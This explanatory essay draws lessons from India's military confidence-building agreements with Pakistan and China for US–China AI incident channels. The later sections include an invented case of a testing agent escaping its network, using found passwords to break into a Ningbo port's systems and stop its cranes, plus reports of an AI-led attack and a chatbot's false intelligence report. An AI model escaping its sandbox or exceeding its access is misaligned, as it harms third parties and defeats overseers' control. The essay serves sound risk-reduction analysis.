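# What India's military agreements with China and Pakistan teach about AI crisis stability

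## Confidence-building measures and India's two disputed borders

India has unsettled borders with Pakistan and China, and all three countries have nuclear weapons. India fought China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1947–48, 1965, 1971 and 1999. Since the early 1970s it has made about a dozen military agreements with the two countries, which diplomats call confidence-building measures. The agreements are meant to keep a stray aircraft, a missile test or a lost patrol from starting a war that neither government wants. None of them moves a border or settles a claim.

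A confidence-building measure is an agreed step, such as a hotline, a notice or a limit on forces, meant to make surprise or misreading less likely without settling the dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the practice. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum on a direct link on 20 June 1963, and a teletype line was working by 30 August. The Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation, counts the memorandum as the first arms control agreement between the two. Notices of exercises and missile tests came later. *Stimson's South Asia Programming to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* describes the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, carrying this "toolbox" to South Asia in 1992. By then India and Pakistan already had a military hotline and three similar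 written agreements.

The term "confidence-building measure" is loose, and the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk-Reduction Measures in Southern Asia* applies it even to trade and cultural exchanges. The military measures come in three kinds, all familiar from everyday disputes.

Communication measures give the two sides a way to talk. The Indian and Pakistani armies have the DGMO hotline, a telephone line between their directors general of military operations, who run operations at each army's headquarters. The two generals or their assistants speak on it almost every Tuesday, according to *Ceasefire Violations in Jammu and Kashmir* (Jacob 2017), which drew on interviews with officers from both countries.

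A notification measure requires one side to tell the other about an event, before or after it happens. India and Pakistan, for instance, must notify each other at least three days before the launch window for a ballistic missile test opens.

Some agreements limit forces by restricting what troops or weapons may do, or where they may be. For example, Indian and Pakistani combat aircraft must normally stay ten kilometres away from the other country's airspace. A buffer zone, a strip that both sides agree not to patrol, is another such limit.

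A hotline is useless if nobody answers or if the listener thinks the caller is lying. Notices help only with planned events and with accidents that someone is willing to admit. Limits work even when the two sides are not talking, but only while each can see that the other is keeping them.

India and Pakistan have also observed military limits without a written agreement. *Military Confidence Building Measures between India and Pakistan* (2025), from CLAWS, an Indian think tank on land warfare, recounts how the two countries informally agreed to keep their air forces out of the 1965 skirmish in Kutch, an open, desert-like area where infantry had no natural cover. Both kept to the agreement. In the 1971 war, with no formal arrangement, both avoided bombing the other's population centres, dams and irrigation works.

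### How a precaution comes to look like an attack

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike first or escalate out of fear or error. A crisis can be unstable even without an aggressor, because of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through accident, misreading or loss of control rather than by a leader's choice.

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each keep missiles in a few depots. Gunmen kill forty soldiers in A, and A's public blames B. A's generals have no plan to attack, but they worry that B will expect revenge and destroy the depots first. They truck the missiles into the countryside at night. In the morning, B's analysts see empty depots in satellite pictures and can't tell whether the trucks are hiding the missiles or preparing to launch them. B's generals have no plan to attack either, but aircraft parked in rows are easy to destroy,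 so they arm some of theirs and get them into the air. A's radar operators see the armed aircraft circling near the border, which looks like preparation for the attack A feared.

Each government has now taken one defensive step, and each has more reason to fire first than it did the day before, because the side that waits may lose the weapons it was trying to protect.

Any of the three kinds of measure could interrupt this. A's director of operations could call B's and explain the trucks. If A had to give notice of such movements, B's analysts would have known about this one before they saw the pictures. A limit that kept armed aircraft well back from the border would have given A's radar operators more time and less to fear. But B's generals know that A's director of operations would make the same reassuring call if A were planning an attack.

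People disagree about how close India and Pakistan have come to such a spiral. *Crisis Prevention and Management in South Asia* (Cervasio, Wheeler and McClafferty, 2024), a report from the think tank BASIC, sets out both sides. Strobe Talbott, then the American deputy secretary of state, wrote that President Clinton thought the 1999 fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir, had brought the world closer to nuclear war than the Cuban missile crisis had. Talbott added that the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers had not realised how close they were. In 2000 India's president, K. R. Narayanan, rejected such talk as alarmist and blamed the danger on those who, unlike India, would not promise never to use nuclear weapons first, by which he meant Pakistan.

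The Indian and Pakistani specialists whom BASIC brought together in 2023 and 2024 also found the "flashpoint" label overdone. Each side trusted the other to show restraint in a crisis. Cervasio and colleagues take that confidence seriously but worry about its effects, because both governments have become more willing to use limited force in the belief that it will stay limited. The specialists gave their views before India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes in May 2025.

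### The Line of Control

Britain divided the subcontinent into India and Pakistan when it left in August 1947. The ruler of Jammu and Kashmir, a princely state between the two, joined India. Pakistan contested this, and the new countries fought over the territory until the end of 1948. In 1949 they agreed on a temporary ceasefire line through it. They fought again in 1971, mainly over what became Bangladesh, and in 1972 they renamed the ceasefire line the Line of Control, the mapped military line that still divides Kashmir between them.

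Officers from both armies drew that line on maps that both sides accepted. It has no border pillars or other markings on the ground, and Jacob calls it a notional line. A soldier on a ridge in fog may not know which side he is on, but if the two headquarters argue about a bunker, they can consult the same map.

The Line of Control is part of the India–Pakistan border, which runs about 3,000 kilometres from the Arabian Sea to the Himalayas. Roughly the last thousand kilometres cross the contested region. In the south of that region, where Indian-held Jammu meets Pakistan's Punjab province, India calls the line the international border, while Pakistan calls it a "working boundary" because it does not accept that the border there is final. In the far north, around the Siachen glacier, the armies face each other along what India calls the Actual Ground Position Line.

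Jacob describes the forces on these lines as of 2017. India had two army corps on the Line of Control, with five or six battalions of the Border Security Force, a paramilitary service, under army command. Small patrols went out every night, varied their routes, and laid ambushes where they expected militants to cross. Further south, the Border Security Force held the front, with the army behind it. Pakistan had its 23rd Division on the Line of Control and the Punjab Rangers facing Jammu. The Rangers formally answer to the interior ministry but take their officers from the army. Pakistani units laid fewer ambushes because they did not expect infiltrators from the Indian side.

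India has also built a fence, mostly between 500 metres and three or four kilometres back from the Line of Control, and both countries have mined parts of the frontier, in some places since 1947. Rain and landslides move the mines, and a retired Pakistani general told Jacob that some had ended up in areas nobody meant to mine. An explosion there can look like enemy action even if neither side did anything that day.

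### The Line of Actual Control

The Line of Actual Control between Indian-held and Chinese-held territory is undemarcated, and the two sides disagree on its course and even its length. Bhatia (2022), a retired Indian lieutenant general, gives the usual Indian figure of 3,488 kilometres in *Post Wuhan Imperative to Ensure Peace and Tranquility*, while Chinese officials have spoken of about 2,000.

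India and China dispute two large areas. In the west, China administers Aksai Chin, a high plateau bordering Tibet and Xinjiang, and India claims it. In the east, India administers Arunachal Pradesh, and China claims most of it as part of Tibet. According to the summary of the *Protocol on Modalities for the Implementation of Confidence-Building Measures* (2005) in PA-X, a database of peace agreements, both areas have few people or resources, but both governments give them great strategic weight.

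The phrase "line of actual control" goes back to a letter of November 1959 in which China's premier, Zhou Enlai, proposed that both armies pull back twenty kilometres from the line up to which each exercised actual control. India refused. In the autumn of 1962 Chinese troops overran Indian positions in both disputed areas, after which Beijing declared a unilateral ceasefire and withdrew its forces behind what it regarded as the 1959 line. The two sides signed no joint document, and each kept its own view of where the other's forces should be. This is the main reason that India's line with China has no agreed map, unlike the line in Kashmir, which Indian and Pakistani officers drew together.

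India and China have since tried to agree on where the line runs. In the 1993 *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace and Tranquility*, held in the PA-X database, they promised to check jointly, when necessary, the segments on which their views differed. In 1996 they agreed to exchange maps showing where each thought the line ran. According to the encyclopedia entry *Agreement on Military Confidence Building Measures, 1996*, the exchange stopped around 2002 or 2003 because the two versions were so far apart. In the preamble to the 2005 protocol, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, they still looked forward to "early clarification and confirmation" of the line. By 2013 the negotiators had dropped that wording and were writing rules for places with "no common understanding" of the line.

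Mapping is hard partly because a government that puts a line on paper seems to give up its claim to everything beyond it. Negotiators in 1993 tried to remove that worry with a clause saying that references to the line do not prejudice either side's position on the boundary, but this was evidently not enough.

As a result, the areas the two sides patrol overlap. An Indian patrol that walks to the end of what India considers its territory may have walked several kilometres into what China considers its own, and the same is true of Chinese patrols. Patrols can therefore meet even when both are following their orders exactly. One such confrontation turned deadly in June 2020. The Indian Army and the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, a paramilitary force, hold the Indian side. China's People's Liberation Army holds the other, and its Western Theatre Command has covered the whole frontier since a reorganisation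 in 2016.

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, India tested a device in 1974, and India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998. Khan (2021), in *Trilateral Strategic Confidence Building Measures in Southern Asia*, sees a growing potential for major crises on either frontier. The two frontiers are hard to treat separately because a missile that India builds with China in mind can also reach Pakistan. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former Pakistani brigadier, has called this a "strategic trilemma". However, the agreements below are all bilateral, and no measure binds all three countries.

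### The agreements

The dates are those of signature, except for the hotline and the ceasefire, which the two armies set up without a treaty.

| Date | Parties | Agreement | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the 1971 war | India, Pakistan | DGMO hotline | Communication | Telephone line between the two armies' directors general of military operations |
| 31 December 1988 | India, Pakistan | Nuclear installations | Limit on forces, notification | No attacks on each other's nuclear sites; lists of sites exchanged every 1 January |
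| 6 April 1991 | India, Pakistan | Military exercises | Notification, limit on forces | Advance notice of large exercises and troop movements near the border |
| 6 April 1991 | India, Pakistan | Airspace | Limit on forces, notification | Combat aircraft stay 10 km from the other's airspace; notice of air exercises close to it |
| 7 September 1993 | India, China | Peace and tranquillity | Limit on forces, notification | Respect for the Line of Actual Control; minimum forces, with ceilings to be agreed later |
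| 29 November 1996 | India, China | Military confidence-building measures | Limit on forces, notification | Reductions in forces, notices and verification; exchange of maps of the line |
| 25 November 2003 | India, Pakistan | Ceasefire | Limit on forces | No firing across the Line of Control, the international border or the Siachen line |
| 11 April 2005 | India, China | Protocol on implementation | Limit on forces, notification, communication | Procedure for patrols that meet face to face; information on troop movements; regular meetings |
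| 3 October 2005 | India, Pakistan | Missile tests | Notification, limit on forces | Three days' notice of ballistic missile tests; launch sites at least 40 km from the line |
| 21 February 2007 | India, Pakistan | Nuclear accidents | Notification | Immediate notice of a nuclear weapon accident that could endanger the other side |
| 17 January 2012 | India, China | Working mechanism | Communication | Regular talks between senior officials on keeping the border calm |
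| 23 October 2013 | India, China | Border defence cooperation | Limit on forces, communication | No following of the other side's patrols where the line is unclear; right to ask for clarification |

Most of the agreements combine different kinds of measures. PA-X's *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations* makes exceptions to the ten-kilometre rule for combat aircraft from eight listed airfields near the border, four on each side, which may come within five kilometres, and for unarmed transport aircraft, which may come within one. If an aircraft strays across by mistake, its own air force must investigate at once and send the findings to the other air force's headquarters. The two air forces are to use the telephone line between the army headquarters for urgent matters, so in an emergency a limit on forces depends on a communication measure.

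The missile agreement has a similar structure. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, requires each side to give notice at least three days before a five-day launch window opens. The planned impact area must be at least 75 kilometres from the border (70 in some summaries), and the flight path must stay at least 40 kilometres away. The agreement covers ballistic missiles launched from land or sea against surface targets, but not cruise missiles.

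The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, calls for India and Pakistan to use the DGMO hotline and a second hotline between their foreign secretaries, who are their top career diplomats. Either government can withdraw from this agreement or the missile agreement on six months' notice.

India and Pakistan signed the 1988 pact before either had declared a nuclear arsenal. The definition in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) includes enrichment and reprocessing plants and any installation that holds nuclear fuel or material, whatever the material is for. Newspapers often describe the pact more narrowly as protecting civilian sites, as the Tribune does in *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations*.

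The Indian–Chinese agreements left much to be settled later. In 1993 the two governments agreed to reduce their forces "to ceilings to be mutually agreed", to avoid exercises of "specified levels" in zones still to be identified, and to work out verification through consultations. India and Pakistan could write "10 kms" into a treaty because they had a line, or at least a map of one, to measure from, which India and China lacked. Twenty years later, India and China were still dealing with the consequences. In the 2013 *Agreement on Border Defence Cooperation*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, they told their troops not to tail each other's patrols in the unclear areas and to show "maximum self-restraint" if they met. The agreement mentions a hotline between the two military headquarters only as something they "may also consider". Officials in the working mechanism of 2012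 may not discuss how to resolve the boundary question, according to Kangla Online, an Indian news site that quoted the agreement.

India and Pakistan signed a memorandum on nuclear risks at Lahore in February 1999, and within months they were fighting at Kargil. Talks on new measures resumed only in 2004, in the calm after the 2003 ceasefire, and produced the second hotline and the agreements of 2005 and 2007. According to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), the two countries had agreed on no new nuclear measure in the seventeen years since. The 2003 ceasefire was unusual because the two directors general agreed on it during their weekly call, whereas those of 1949, 1965 and 1971 had each followed a war, as the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, points out. Pakistan's prime minister had announced a halt to firing along the Line of Control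 two days before the ceasefire took effect, according to the Indian government's answer to parliament in the Lok Sabha's *Indo-Pak Peace Process* (2003).

### Why people who work on AI study this record

The measures now under discussion between the United States and China are of the same three kinds. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to establish an AI incident channel, a bilateral line for serious and urgent cases in which an AI system malfunctions, is stolen or misused, or does something unexpected. There are also proposals for rules on notifying the other side, and for limits near contested borders on autonomous systems, meaning machines, such as drones, that carry out some or all of their task without a person directing each step. No crisis has tested any of these measures, so the evidence has to come from rivals who tried similar ones earlier. South Asia shows how such measures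 work during fighting, which the Cold War, the usual comparison, mostly does not. American and Soviet leaders, as Cervasio and colleagues note, believed that any use of force between them would escalate quickly towards nuclear war. India and Pakistan, however, have fought each other while both had nuclear weapons, and Indian and Chinese soldiers have killed each other on a frontier covered by five agreements. The comparison with South Asia is imperfect because the United States and China share no land border, and because attribution, which means working out who caused an event and whether they meant to, may be much harder for an AI system than for a patrol or an aircraft.

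## What the United States and China have agreed on AI incidents, and what is proposed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to it, and no second round followed. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the stall to the make-up of the delegations. It recommends that each government send both senior officials and technical experts, and that the talks exclude export controls.

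Six months after Geneva, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The statement resembles a limit on forces because it restricts what a machine may do with a weapon, but the leaders did not define control or agree on a way to check it.

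AI came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). Bessent thought Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry spokesperson said only that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments, and did not mention a protocol (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*).

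Four months later, at trade talks in New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the talks had not covered chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reported that Bessent also spoke of an emergency hotline and said the two sides should reach a common view on the risk of runaway AI agents.

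A commentator on the Chinese business site Huxiu thinks a near miss prompted the proposal. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on what the two governments discussed, retells a CNN story of 18 September. According to CNN, an intelligence analyst with American special operations forces used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to analyse a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report, saw that it did not hold up, and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter. Neither government has connected the channel to the ship, so the only evidence for the link is the timing.

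### Two texts of one agreement

The White House published a fact sheet on Friday 25 September, the day Xi's state visit to Washington ended, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. The wording below is from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which reproduces both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agree on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
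| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Super Intelligence (SI) is the Trump administration's name for all AI. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text of the following day uses "AI" throughout. The difference may matter little while diplomats are writing about views and benefits, but it could matter more in an urgent message. A Chinese duty officer who translates "SI incident" literally may think it involves a machine smarter than any human, when the sender means an ordinary software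 agent that has gone wrong.

The two texts describe the channel in almost the same words and give little detail. Neither obliges anyone to report an incident, so the governments have promised a communication measure but not yet a notification measure. In 2007, by contrast, India and Pakistan agreed which nuclear weapon accidents to report, how fast and on which lines. The September agreement is closer to the one India and China signed in 1993, which left force ceilings for later.

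Neither text includes Bessent's threshold of incidents that could threaten national security. The difficulty, according to the Huxiu article, is that someone has to judge whether a threat is serious enough, and Chinese officials, who insist on reciprocity, do not want the United States to make that judgement for both sides.

The texts also don't name anyone to operate the channel. Bessent led the talks for the United States, probably because AI came up inside the trade negotiations, but a treasury has no obvious means of judging what a runaway agent is doing. The Huxiu article found no Chinese agency that had clearly taken responsibility for the other end. Naming operators would not be enough, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, because neither government has a structure that combines the ability to test models with authority over national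 security and the job of coordinating diplomacy. The telephone line between India and Pakistan connected two generals who already ran their armies' operations, but the AI incident channel has no equivalent pair of officials.

The governments also set no response time. In mid-November, their public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

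Trump and Xi had also described the purpose of the talks in different tones. Before the summit, Trump wrote on social media about Super Intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and said China held the same position. At the White House, Xi called for AI to stay under human control. In the same statements, the two governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

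### What November added

At a gala in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the American aims more fully. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that each government would be able to use the planned channel to warn the other promptly if something went seriously wrong with one of its own models. The wider dialogue would let them compare how they review models before release and how they keep people responsible for oversight. An incident involving a government's own models is a narrower trigger than the one Bessent proposed in September. It leaves out, for example, an attack by criminals in a third country using a model that nobody can trace.

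Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. In its readout, China promised to develop an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to cooperate more on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails but does not describe them. Bessent also said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. But no written statement issued after the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

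Neither government appears to have published an outcome from the dialogue round due in November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, still describes the round as scheduled for that month. So at the start of December, the two countries had only agreed to build the incident channel.

### The channel IAPS proposes

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has produced the most detailed designs. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* made provisional recommendations soon after the Beijing summit. It limits the term "AI incident" to a single event that endangers life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response.

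Elmgren and Koh's definition excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines. It would also exclude the cargo ship case, because the senior analyst stopped the operation before anyone needed to respond. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado would count patterns of incidents as well as single events. A dozen small failures of the same model in a dozen countries could qualify under their approach but not under Elmgren and Koh's.

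Elmgren and Koh want the channel to carry only technical facts. Operators would not use it to argue over blame, trade intelligence, or dispute AI policy. Either side would use other channels to raise a clearly hostile act that it attributes to the other's government.

Use of the channel would be voluntary, and neither side would gain an advantage from joining. Elmgren and Koh worry that China may demand concessions for taking part, as they say it has done with earlier arrangements. They argue that a government canneasily demand concessions for a channel it needs itself, and they see signs that both governments now need one. In the United States, Anthropic's decision to restrict the release of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, seems to have moved the Trump administration towards closer oversight of the most advanced models. China's 2025 national emergency plan listed AI security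 incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This is evidence that each government worries about AI, but a government that worries about AI accidents could still find it useful to withhold the channel.

Elmgren and Koh would put civilian agencies in charge, because an angry government tends to cut military contacts first. The State Department would lead for the United States, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with the leading AI companies. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notices with Russia. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and assesses models before release. Elmgren and Koh also consider giving the Cyberspace Administration the lead, which would get messages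 to engineers sooner.

The two ends would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the operators in practice, much as the Indian and Pakistani armies talk on Tuesdays whether or not anything has happened. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Elmgren and Koh divide use of the channel into three tiers, each with its own rules for when and how the operators use it. They borrow the distinctions from the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an industry body's brief that treats the three activities in its title separately. Operators could hold a note about a new kind of failure until the next routine exchange, but they would need to report the theft of a model sooner.

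Speed is one reason they want a new line at all. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries, they write, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Another is expertise, since the person who answers an ordinary hotline may not know what stolen model weights are. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it.)

After the September agreement, IAPS followed up with a memo, *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification*, on how to get the channel running quickly. It recommends a standard written template for serious incidents, a list of recipients, and examples of when to send a message. Unlike a call, a written message lets engineers and translators on both sides work from the same words, and nobody has to be available when it arrives. Elmgren and Koh suggest basing the template's categories on existing work, including the OECD's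 common reporting framework for AI incidents.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also written for IAPS, Godek and Elmgren propose a second body to go with the line. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss encounters at sea. The new body's officials would agree on definitions, share information about risks and domestic rules, work out the procedure for notices, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, on both the civilian and the military side. Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI problems in the physical world, such as a collision with a drone, to adapted versions of the existing defence channels.

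A government that had not taken part in such a dialogue would probably, when called, ask the caller to explain what an AI incident is.

### What Chinese commentators want from it

According to the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, China has not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which has left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. In a 2026 speech excerpted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, Xi spoke in general terms about technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

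The fullest Chinese list of questions for the two sides to settle comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, written before the November round, draws on a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that both sides meant to take up specific questions next. According to the article, they should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They should then decide which events to report, how quickly and with what information, and how to deal with a side that fails to report.

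Yuyuan Tantian disagrees with IAPS about whether incident reporting should be binding. Its writer wants binding requirements rather than a spoken commitment, arguing that without reports nobody can build up the record of cases needed to learn how the risks develop. Elmgren and Koh deliberately impose no enforceable commitments, because they think both governments might accept a modest channel. If reporting is voluntary, however, neither side can interpret the other's silence, which may mean that all is well or that someone decided not to call. A binding rule would make silence a breach, giving a government that is late for innocent reasons a motive to conceal the incident altogether.

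Yuyuan Tantian would also include AI in the wider exchange between the two countries and give more governments a say. The IAPS channel is limited to the two countries, because a small group is easier to coordinate and has fewer political disputes.

### One incident, step by step

An invented case shows where these choices matter. A company in California is testing a software agent that looks for security flaws in the company's own products. At 02:10 UTC on 3 February, early evening in California and mid-morning in China, the agent escapes its test network. It finds working passwords online and uses them to enter the scheduling system of a port operator in Ningbo, on China's east coast. It changes thousands of records in pursuit of its test, and this stops the port's cranes.

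An incident involving an OpenAI agent and the company Hugging Face was, according to IAPS, the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out an attack from start to finish without its developer intending it. Both companies are based in the United States, so the incident did not require diplomacy between governments.

The port's engineers in Ningbo are the first to notice logins from American addresses and damaged records, with no demand for ransom, which is what sabotage by a state would look like. They call the police and the Cyberspace Administration. It is night in California, and an engineer there doesn't find the agent's logs and shut the agent down until 16:05 UTC, just after eight in the morning. By then Chinese officials have had most of a day to form a view of who did this.

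The company now has to decide whether to tell its government. In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only two jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since passed a law that gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), but that deadline is too long to help here. The company's lawyers may advise waiting, since an early admission could be expensive. A company that already works with CAISI at least knows whom to call. Suppose it calls, and CAISI's engineers spend the morning going through the logs.

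CAISI writes up the facts and the State Department sends them. The fields below are also invented, but they follow Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident and cover most of the questions on Yuyuan Tantian's list.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Notice 1, 3 February, 21:40 UTC; next message by 23:40 UTC |
| Kind of incident | Unexpected behaviour of an AI system; no sign so far of theft or misuse |
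| What happened | A software agent left its test network at 02:10 UTC and entered outside computers |
| Where | A port operator in Ningbo; possibly others |
| Situation now | The company stopped the agent at 16:05 UTC; copies may exist elsewhere |
| How to check | Internet addresses, account names and the time of each login |
| Unknown | How the agent left the test network; whether it planted anything |
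| Request | Block the listed addresses; report any activity after 16:05 UTC |
| Contact | A duty officer at the State Department and an engineer at CAISI |

The notice arrives at 05:40 Beijing time, nineteen and a half hours after the agent escaped. The foreign ministry's duty officer, a diplomat, passes it to the Cyberspace Administration, whose technicians compare the addresses and times with the port's own logs. The "how to check" row is the most useful one in the notice, because an attacker would send the same reassurance, but the technicians can check the listed logins against the port's records.

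A match proves that this agent did the damage and gives the port something to block, but it cannot rule out that someone in Washington wanted the damage done. The IAPS channel is meant for accidents and other shared risks, while hostile acts by a state are handled elsewhere. For those nineteen hours, Chinese officials had reason to treat the incident as a hostile act. If their security services had already taken charge, the notice would have gone to an agency that was no longer making the decisions.

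Beijing could have shortened the wait by writing first to ask whether the listed addresses belonged to anyone the Americans knew. The 2013 border agreement between India and China gave each side the right to ask the other for clarification. The September texts include no such right, although a voluntary channel would let either side ask a question as well as send a notice.

A binding deadline would raise a different problem. If it ran from the agent's escape, the US government could be in breach before it had heard of the incident. If it ran from when the government learned of the escape, the company's lawyers would in effect decide when that period began.

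If a Chinese company's AI agent caused damage in the United States, it may be unclear which government should notify the other. Chinese developers already rent advanced American computing power from cloud providers outside China, according to IAPS. If a Chinese company's agent running on such machines in a third country damaged a hospital network in Ohio, the cloud provider might hold the logs, and each government could reasonably expect the other to send the notice.

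## Three views of what such measures can do

Specialists disagree about whether a notice like the one about the port in Ningbo would calm anyone. Some think that narrow, routine measures prevent wars neither side wants, because they supply facts when fear is highest and work even between enemies. Others think the measures depend on political will, so they work in quiet years but fail in the worst crises. Several Chinese and some American critics think the measures can make matters worse. Some people accept parts of more than one view. Most of the arguments come from older disputes over warships, missiles and border patrols.

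### Routine measures prevent wars that nobody wants

During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders accepted that they might one day fight each other, but they still shared an interest in preventing inadvertent escalation. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre apply this reasoning to military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), an early and unusually full case for such measures from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

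These measures can work even if the two governments do not trust each other. A Pakistani general who believes nothing that Indian officials say about their intentions can still read India's notice of a missile test, watch the radar, and see whether the missile flies when and where India said it would. *Confidence Building Measures And Norm Diffusion In South Asia* (Nair and Basu, 2021) describes the aim as credible evidence that a feared threat is absent.

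The American strategist Thomas Schelling made a related argument about nuclear weapons in 1984. As Cervasio and colleagues summarise it, he thought the most important way to reduce the danger was for each side to convince the other that it saw no advantage in striking first. He also distinguished measures that reduce anxiety during a crisis from measures that build confidence over years, though the same measure can do both. Cervasio and colleagues cite the 1988 pact on nuclear installations as an example. Indian and Pakistani officials exchanged their lists of sites on schedule in January 2002, only weeks after gunmen attacked the Indian parliament and in the middle of the largest military stand-off between the two countries. They did so again after the Mumbai attack of 2008. One participant in the dialogues that Cervasio and colleagues organised thought each exchange helped to calm the crisis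 at the time. That judgement can't be tested, but the exchanges did at least show each government that the other was still keeping an agreement.

Horowitz and Scharre's model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by their warships, set up ways to signal where ships and submarines were, and arranged regular meetings. The agreement gave captains rules to follow while the two navies continued to compete.

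Horowitz and Scharre think such rules matter even more for machines than for captains. A young officer on a disputed ridge can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". An autonomous system follows its programming even when the programming no longer suits the situation. If the system has no radio link, its commanders cannot call it back, so it could keep fighting after both governments had agreed to stop. And if a drone fires on a patrol, the officers on the other side may not know whether a leader ordered the attack or the drone did something no commander wanted.

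Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement". Rivals cannot inspect each other's code, but they can watch how a drone behaves, such as whether it keeps out of a forbidden area or holds its fire. The best rules would be ones that hurt the side that breaks them. For example, if an army kills enemies who surrender, others will soon refuse to surrender. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that autonomous ships and aircraft could fire only after someone fired at them, since no machine would start the shooting if everyone kept to that rule. The two sides could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents, so the agreement would combine all three kinds of measure.

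Horowitz and Scharre also describe a case in which such rules collapsed. Submarines in the First World War could obey the old law on stopping merchant ships only by surfacing, which left them open to attack. Navies tried to regulate submarines, but the advantage of ignoring the rules was too great.

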